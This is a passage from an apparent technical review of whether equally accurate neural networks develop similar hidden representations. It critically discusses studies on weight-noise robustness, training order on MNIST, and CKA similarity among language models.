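Two networks can both generalise perfectly and still have very different hidden layers. Suppose the task is to output the first of two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. Two hidden units compute a·x₁ and c·x₂. The output multiplies the first unit by 1/a and ignores the second, so it equals x₁ for any nonzero a and any c. With a = 1 and c = 0, the hidden layer represents only x₁. With a = 1 and c = 10, the irrelevant x₂ accounts for most of the layer's variance. The linear CKA between these two layers is about 0.01.

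Braun and colleagues prove more generally that choosing the solution with the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset still leaves the hidden layer free to represent irrelevant inputs. Robustness to input noise doesn't remove this freedom either.

Robustness to noise in the weights does. In the example, errors in the output weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the hidden weights do more damage when the output weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error is proportional to

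a² + c² + 1/a²

which is lowest at a = 1 (or −1) and c = 0. In general, the most robust solutions all have the same table of similarities between inputs, and they differ only by rotations of the hidden layer. Since training often favours small weights, Braun and colleagues suggest that this preference, rather than generalisation, could explain why separate networks end up alike.

They also rescaled or duplicated hidden units in ReLU networks trained on MNIST, or added units that the output ignores, without changing what the networks computed. Test error stayed the same, but the altered networks lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. In another test, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any training image's predicted class.

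Training would never produce the elephants, and the theory deliberately leaves out how training arrives at a solution. It shows that good generalisation alone doesn't force two networks' hidden layers to match. Experiments are needed to find out whether the hidden layers of trained networks actually differ in this way.

### Traces of earlier training

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with pairs of networks that started from the same weights. One network in each pair learned the MNIST digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 and then 0–4. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

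In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached at least 97% accuracy with a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. At that stage, 1 − CKA averaged 0.139 over two hidden layers. In a longer run with five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 further training steps, so continued training on the same data did not remove the difference. A version in which both networks saw all ten digits throughout, upright or rotated, gave similar results.

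The hidden layers still contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 labelled examples per digit, and the classifiers' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two histories.

The networks matched in accuracy but not in behaviour, although Mutlu interprets these results as a difference in representation despite matching behaviour. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.74% of images. The highest disagreement possible with these error rates is 2.92%. If Mutlu measured error and disagreement on the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes. In that case, the equality that Jiang and colleagues found between disagreement and error would fail here, because disagreement was nearly twice the error.

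The study also lacks a comparison with pairs that had the same history but different seeds. If such pairs differed by 0.139 or more, the order of the digits would matter no more than a change of seed. The results do show that equally accurate networks can remain different after long training on the same data, at least for small networks on an easy task.

### Similar representations and wrong answers

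Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for cases where models represent problems similarly without sharing success in solving them. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models from eight families. For the main analysis, they grouped the problems by how many of 14 models solved them. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where average CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

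Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

The first half of this conclusion needs a correction for the similarity that models have before training. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture and the input text. The raw scores may also include chance similarity, because each group contained only about 200 problems and the models' layers have thousands of units.

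The claim about reasoning is even weaker. The researchers compared activations at the last word or word fragment of each problem, before the models had written any working. Late layers prepare the next word or fragment, and the models split text differently, so their late layers could diverge even if they would solve the problem the same way. But the study gives a good reason not to treat high CKA as a sign of correct answers, because in three of the four subjects it was higher on problems that most models got wrong.

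### Inference in each direction

Disagreement on new data sets a lower limit on error. If two networks disagree on 20% of images, their average error is at least 10%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because two networks can make all the same mistakes. Estimating error from disagreement requires labelled examples from the same kind of data to check calibration.

Similar hidden layers on training data are even weaker evidence of better generalisation. Linear students that memorise the same noise can be identical, and in the signal-to-noise model, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. CCA distance would be a credible predictor of generalisation if it could rank networks by accuracy when they have the same width and are trained with the same learning rate to the same loss. If the widths differ, CCA distance would have to be adjusted for chance similarity and predict accuracy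 better than width alone does.

High accuracy guarantees that networks have similar outputs, but not similar hidden layers. When accurate networks also have similar hidden layers, this may be because they share an architecture, learning rate, training history and bias towards small weights.

The 2018 label experiment held most of these factors constant, so it supports a link between true labels and similar late layers. It can't show that generalisation itself produces the similarity, because changing the labels also changed how training proceeded. Separating these effects would require comparing networks that fit the same true labels equally well, with the same training settings, but differ in test accuracy.
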